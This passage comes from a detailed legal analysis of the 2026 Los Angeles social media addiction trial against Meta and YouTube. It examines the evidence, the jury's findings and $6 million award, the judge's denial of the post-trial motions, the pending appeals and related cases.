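Instagram's newer tools are not evidence that the app was safe when K.G.M. joined. A reminder launched in 2021, for example, could not have interrupted her use in 2015. Mosseri told the jury that the app she signed up for "was very different." His testimony helps Meta where the earlier app lacked features that later kept people scrolling, but hurts Meta where it lacked protections.

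The tools are better evidence of how the companies behaved. They suggest that Meta and YouTube came to see overuse as a problem and could address it. A break reminder is so simple that Instagram could probably have built one years earlier. The tools also helped the defense against punitive damages, because a company that keeps adding protections seems less likely to be consciously disregarding children's safety. Istook called them "Band-Aids" on apps still designed to hold a child's attention.

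California's Evidence Code generally bars plaintiffs from using a precaution taken after an injury to prove negligence, so that companies aren't afraid to make their products safer. Plaintiffs can sometimes use this evidence for other purposes, such as showing that a precaution was possible. News reports don't explain how Kuhl applied the rule to tools the companies had brought up themselves.

Take a Break and Quiet Mode were released while K.G.M. was still a minor, so they could in principle have limited the harm in her later teens. Quiet Mode would have offered her little new, since she had already tried turning off YouTube's notifications and had turned them back on. Take a Break had been available for about three months when she spent 16.2 hours on Instagram in one day. It isn't clear from the press accounts whether she had it on or had heard of it.

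## The verdict and the judge's review of the evidence

The lawyers gave their closing arguments on March 12, 2026, after nearly five weeks of evidence. Nine of the twelve jurors had to agree on each question.

### What each side asked the jurors to rely on

Lanier relied mainly on internal documents. Central to his case was a Meta diagram of a feedback loop in which heavy use worsens a person's symptoms and the symptoms drive more use. Luciano-Adams quotes him as saying that it "shows social media contributes to the harms of people that are already vulnerable." With the diagram, he could accept most of what Meta had proved about K.G.M.'s family and still argue that Instagram had made her worse. The diagram suggests that someone at Meta had thought about vulnerable users, but not that K.G.M. was in such a loop. It is also consistent with Krishna's view that the illness came first, because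 a loop has no obvious starting point.

To explain "substantial factor", Lanier showed the jurors a cupcake and said a very small amount of baking soda had made it rise, WTOP reported. The analogy correctly illustrates that a cause can be small, but it relies on an effect nobody disputes. The jurors had to decide whether Instagram's design had affected K.G.M. at all.

Schmidt spent much of his closing on K.G.M.'s medical records and family. He said Lanier was asking jurors to find that her life would be "meaningfully different" if they looked only at Instagram, and that the evidence had shown "just the opposite." The day before, jurors had watched the recorded deposition of Thomas Suberman, the psychiatrist who mainly blamed family conflict but also said, "I think social media played some part." Under the substantial factor test, that remark may have mattered more than his view of the main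 cause, although "some part" could include bullying by other users.

Li asked the jurors to consider how K.G.M. had stopped using YouTube heavily. She had admitted that she "just kinda lost interest" after her use peaked in 2014, when she was 8. He said YouTube was "a toy that Miss G.M. picked up and put down" and that she had done so more than ten years earlier. He also quoted a 2020 lecture in which Bagot, K.G.M.'s own expert, had said the site appeared to be a "net positive" for children because they could use it without seeking other people's approval. A site can benefit children overall and still harm one child, but the quotation made it harder for Bagot to present YouTube as the start of K.G.M.'s addiction.

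Li also argued that K.G.M. had originally brought no claim against YouTube and had said so under oath. WTOP describes her as an adult when she and her mother filed the case, but she was 17 in July 2023, so Li may have been referring to a later filing. The omission suggests that YouTube was not the first app K.G.M. or her lawyers blamed, but it doesn't show that YouTube was harmless, because lawyers often add a defendant after they learn more.

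### Nine days of deliberation

The jurors deliberated for more than 40 hours over nine days, beginning on March 13. On Friday, March 20, they sent Kuhl a question about calculating damages. Damages came after liability on the forms, so at least nine jurors must already have found against at least one company.

On Monday the jurors sent another note, which Kuhl read aloud. They were having "difficulty coming to a consensus regarding one defendant" and asked for advice, according to The Standard's *US social media addiction trial jury struggles for consensus*. Kuhl told them to keep deliberating and warned that if they couldn't reach a verdict, another jury would have to hear that part of the case. City News Service's *Jury Deliberations Continue in LA Social Media Trial* (2026) confirms that the jurors didn't name the defendant in the note. Nothing in the note points to YouTube rather than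 Meta, though YouTube is the natural guess because K.G.M. had used it less in her teens and its lawyers had a separate defense.

On Tuesday, March 24, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misleading consumers about the safety of its apps. The Los Angeles jurors returned their verdict the next day. Even if some of them heard the news, it can't explain the whole verdict, because they had reached the question of damages four days earlier.

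### The findings and the award

The jurors answered yes to all seven questions about each company, finding that both had been negligent in design or operation and had failed to warn, and that each failure was a substantial factor in harming K.G.M. The vote on liability was 10–2. Huamani and Ortutay (2026), in *Jury finds Instagram and YouTube liable in a landmark social media addiction*, report that the same two jurors consistently disagreed with the other ten.

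The vote on damages and how to divide them was closer, at 9–3, according to the Daily Journal's *Landmark verdict targets social media design, awards $6 million* (2026). One more dissenter would have left the jury without a verdict on the amount. The jurors also found by clear and convincing evidence that each company had acted with "malice, oppression, or fraud." News reports often shorten this to malice, but the court's damages form listed the three as alternatives, with a single box for yes.

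That finding led to a short second phase the same afternoon. During the first phase, Kuhl had told jurors that they "may not consider the wealth or poverty of any party." Now she read them agreed figures for stockholder equity (what a company owns minus what it owes), which were about $217 billion for Meta and $415 billion for Google's parent company. Lanier told jurors, "You've got to talk to Meta in Meta money." He held up a jar of M&Ms in which each candy stood for a billion dollars, as Michigan Public's *Jury finds Meta and Google negligent in social media harms trial* (2026) describes.

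Schmidt answered that the case concerned one plaintiff, not a generation, and that Meta was "on the right path." He reminded jurors that even Meta's whistleblowers did not accuse it of trying to harm users. Li pointed to parental controls and other tools, some more than ten years old, and conceded that they were "not perfect." The jurors took about 40 minutes to decide.

| | Meta (70%) | YouTube (30%) | Total |
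|---|---|---|---|
| Compensatory damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Punitive damages | $2.1 million | $0.9 million | $3 million |
| Total | $4.2 million | $1.8 million | $6 million |

The punitive damages were tiny relative to the companies' wealth. Meta's $2.1 million was about $1 for every $103,000 of its equity, and the full $3 million was 0.3% of the $1 billion that each of Lanier's M&Ms represented. Lanier told reporters he would have expected a bigger number.

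### What two jurors said afterward

The foreman, Matthew, and another juror, Victoria, spoke to reporters and gave only their first names. Victoria said of Zuckerberg's testimony that "he changed it back and forth, and that didn't sit well with us." AFP's *He's the guru juror says Zuckerberg's testimony sealed Meta's fate* reports that she added that he was "the guru, so to speak," and should have known what he was going to say. Clough (2026), in *How A Texas Pastor Beat Mark Zuckerberg In Landmark Trial*, reports that Lanier attributed the jurors' distrust to having put a well-prepared witness off his guard.

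Her remark helps explain why some evidence mattered even though it proved little on its own. For example, the "milestones" for daily Instagram use came too late to explain K.G.M.'s childhood habits, but they conflicted with what Zuckerberg had said about goals for time spent. But a witness's credibility can't show what a feature did to a child, and Zuckerberg had nothing to do with YouTube. Neither juror's reported remarks explain what persuaded the majority about that company.

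Victoria also said the jurors had looked at K.G.M.'s history and at what the platforms "had in place that was going to possibly prevent any harm." This suggests that missing protections mattered as much to them as the features that held K.G.M.'s attention. Most of the tools the companies showed the jury did not exist when K.G.M. was in elementary school. Victoria's remark doesn't show which protections she had in mind. They could include age checks, but Kuhl had ruled that failing to verify ages could not be a ground for liability.

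Matthew said the deliberations took so long because the jurors went through "each and every witness", not because they were divided. That can't be the whole explanation, given the Monday note, but the two accounts are compatible if the jurors reviewed the evidence to settle their disagreement.

Victoria said the jurors calculated damages by starting from an average salary over 40 years, reduced from 60, and considering what work K.G.M. could realistically do. The $3 million in compensation works out to $75,000 a year over 40 years. That is roughly an average salary, but K.G.M. was able to hold a job, so the jurors probably used earnings to put a dollar value on her suffering rather than as a strict estimate of lost pay. Daily Journal applies the same explanation to the full $6 million. AFP's version, which applies it only to the compensation, is more likely because the jurors set that amount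 before they heard any argument about the amount of punitive damages.

"We wanted them to feel it," Victoria said, but she didn't say which award she meant. Punishment and deterrence are proper aims of punitive damages but not of compensation. Matthew said the jurors had followed the law as the court presented it.

### What the forms leave out

The signed verdict forms for Meta and YouTube do not list any feature, document or witness that persuaded the jury. The ten jurors in the majority may not have agreed on one. They would all have ticked the same box even if four had blamed Instagram's endless feed, three its notifications and three its beauty filters.

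Several descriptions of the verdict are therefore too specific. Daily Journal writes that jurors had to decide whether the companies "knowingly engineered" features such as autoplay to foster addictive use, and Michigan Public writes that jurors found the apps deliberately addictive. The liability questions covered only whether a company was negligent and whether it knew or should have known of a danger. The later finding of malice, oppression or fraud implies something worse than carelessness, but it isn't tied to any particular feature either.

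### The companies ask Kuhl to overturn the verdict

In early May, both companies asked Kuhl for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, a ruling that the law or the evidence cannot support the jury's decision. If she refused, they wanted a new trial. They argued that the verdict "cannot stand" because it rested on third-party content and on features that the First Amendment protects, and that the evidence did not support it, according to Daily Journal's *Meta, Google challenge landmark addiction verdict, seek new trial* (2026).

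Meta's main factual argument was that trial evidence had repeatedly tied K.G.M.'s troubles to what she viewed, not to autoplay or infinite scroll (Novak Jones, *Meta Asks California Judge to Throw out Landmark Social Media Addiction Verdict*). At a June 4 hearing, its lawyers said she had been addicted to third-party content, not to the platforms (Varona, 2026, *Meta Says Section 230 Foils Social Media Addiction Verdict*). According to Hollingsworth LLP's *The 2026 Social Media Verdicts and What They Mean for Tech Companies* (2026), Meta counted messages, likes and photos as third-party content and described the features as merely a means of publishing it.

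Google relied more on the First Amendment. In a reply brief, it accused K.G.M. of assuming that "nothing on YouTube other than third-party videos can be speech" and argued that likes, notifications and curated feeds are also speech, according to MLex's *Google pushes for new trial, judgment in Calif. social media addiction case* (2026).

The two requests required different kinds of review. On a motion for judgment notwithstanding the verdict, a California judge reads the evidence in the way most favorable to the winning side and asks whether a reasonable jury could have reached the verdict. She doesn't decide which witnesses to believe. Kuhl therefore had to assume that the jurors believed K.G.M. when she said autoplay kept her on YouTube for hours, even though her account of her family had changed since her deposition.

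On a motion for a new trial, the judge may weigh the evidence herself, but she can grant the motion for weak evidence only if she is convinced that the jury clearly should have decided differently. Kuhl refused both requests, ruling that the verdict was permissible and that she was not convinced it was clearly wrong. She did not have to say whether she would have voted with the ten jurors in the majority or the two who disagreed.

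### The evidence she found sufficient

Kuhl denied the motions on June 9, 2026, in a 26-page ruling. Social Media Victims Law Center, the firm that filed K.G.M.'s lawsuit, quotes some of the ruling's most useful passages in a press release, *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026). The firm had a strong incentive to choose passages that helped its client. MediaPost quotes other passages.

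| Issue | Meta | YouTube |
|---|---|---|
| Design | Evidence "sufficient to support a finding" that Instagram's features were a substantial factor | Evidence of features that would "maximize engagement to the point of creating addiction" |
| Warning | Meta "never provided adequate warnings" about harm to minors from those features | No passage quoted |
| Punitive damages | Evidence of "willful and conscious disregard" for minors' rights and safety | Evidence "suggesting that YouTube prioritized its own profits" over minors' safety |

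The quoted passages state conclusions without identifying the exhibits or testimony behind them. The trial evidence was strongest on Meta's lack of warnings, since neither K.G.M. nor her mother had ever seen a warning about Instagram's safety. Kuhl could also find support for punitive damages against Meta in Zuckerberg's decision to let people create beauty filters after experts had warned against it.

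The case for punitive damages looks weaker against YouTube. Putting profits ahead of safety is not quite the same as consciously disregarding safety, and "suggesting" is a cautious word for a finding that needed clear and convincing evidence. The documents with the most damaging language, such as the 2012 email about "viewer addiction", had no named author in the reported evidence, so they don't show that someone in charge was involved, as punitive damages require. Goodrow may have been senior enough, but he told the jury that YouTube did not want to addict anyone. The quoted line may be only part of Kuhl's reasoning, and MLex's *California judge declines to overturn social media addiction verdict* (2026) reports that she found ample evidence for the punitive award as a whole.

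### Her answer on content

Kuhl rejected the argument that content had caused the harm, as she had before trial. She wrote that there was substantial evidence that Instagram's features had harmed K.G.M. "regardless of any of the content found on that platform", Godoy reported for Reuters. Kuhl said much the same about YouTube's "design architecture", and noted that the court had repeatedly told jurors not to consider content.

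The instructions are a good legal answer because courts generally presume that jurors follow them, but they are weaker evidence of how the jurors reasoned. Before trial, Kuhl had said that Meta could argue to the jury that content caused K.G.M.'s injuries. The jurors were free to reject that explanation, and K.G.M. gave them a reason to when she testified that being off YouTube bothered her more than the bullying did. Her testimony supports the idea that something other than pleasant content kept her on YouTube, but it doesn't show whether that was a design feature or her wish to be noticed by other people.

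Kuhl's phrase also fits some of K.G.M.'s injuries better than others. An endless feed can keep a girl awake whatever it shows, but K.G.M.'s body dysmorphia is harder to explain without the pictures she saw, unless the jurors attributed it to filters on her own face. The jury awarded one sum for all her injuries, so we can't tell from the verdict how much was for each kind of harm.

### The appeals

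Meta filed its notice of appeal in the second week of July 2026, and YouTube followed on July 13. ABC News' *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026) explained that these notices start an appeal and that the arguments come in later filings. By early December there were no reports of a decision.

The appeals judges will defer to the jurors' view of the facts much as Kuhl did on the first motion, but they can decide the legal questions afresh. Goldman, the law professor, expected the companies to raise Section 230, the First Amendment, causation and the use of product liability law for intangible services. The last argument fits K.G.M.'s case poorly because Kuhl had dismissed the product liability claims in 2023. Massachusetts' highest court ruled in April 2026 that Section 230 did not bar the state's claims about Meta's addictive design. California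 courts may find that court's reasoning persuasive but don't have to follow it.

The general wording of the verdict forms could become a problem on appeal. If the appeal judges decided that Section 230 protects infinite scroll but not notifications or filters, the forms would not show whether the jury had relied on infinite scroll. The judges would then have to decide whether letting the jury consider it had probably changed the result. If they thought it had, another jury might have to hear the case.

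K.G.M. has some protection against this because she won on both claims. The damages form let jurors award compensation if a company's negligence or its failure to warn had harmed her, so the warning claim might support the $3 million even if the design claim failed. The punitive damages would be less secure because jurors based them on the "conduct upon which you base your finding of liability", and part of that conduct would no longer support liability.

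### Later cases that test the same evidence

The case of R.K.C., the Florida minor whose trial was to be the second test in Los Angeles, shows how much usage records can matter. Meta argued that he had opened his Facebook and Instagram accounts only about six months before suing and had averaged 8.5 minutes a day on Instagram and 1.9 on Facebook. He dropped his claims against Meta on July 22 without payment, after settling with the other companies. Jessica Nall, a technology litigator, told Daily Journal that such light use makes it harder to prove that a design feature caused the harm. A plaintiff could instead argue that a few minutes of very harmful videos were enough, but that would bring the case closer to the claims over content that Section 230 generally bars.

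Instagram's records show that K.G.M. used the app for 16.2 hours in one day, which made her a much better plaintiff than R.K.C. for a case about design. She averaged 29 minutes a day on YouTube after 2020, which is closer to R.K.C.'s figures, but the jury still found against YouTube, perhaps because she had used it most as a young child. The dismissal of R.K.C.'s case is weak evidence about the design theory in general, since no jury considered his case. Kuhl scheduled trials for three more plaintiffs starting October 28, 2026.

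In the states' federal case against Meta in Oakland, which concerned the same features, the Ninth Circuit on August 10 dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal on Section 230 before trial. EPIC, a privacy group that had supported the states, notes in *Ninth Circuit Rules That Tech Companies Can't Prematurely Appeal Section 230 Losses* (2026) that the judges ruled only on timing, not on what the law protects. Meta then asked the US Supreme Court to hear the issue. The Ninth Circuit also refused to stop the trial, which was due to start that week, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Celebrates Yet Another Court Order Denying Meta's Attempt* (2026).

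The states accused Meta of harming children in general, so they did not have to prove what had caused one girl's depression. They also had evidence that K.G.M.'s jury probably never saw, including figures on how few teenagers used Take a Break. Other plaintiffs may be able to use that material, but it can't affect K.G.M.'s verdict, because appeals judges generally consider only the evidence from the trial they are reviewing.
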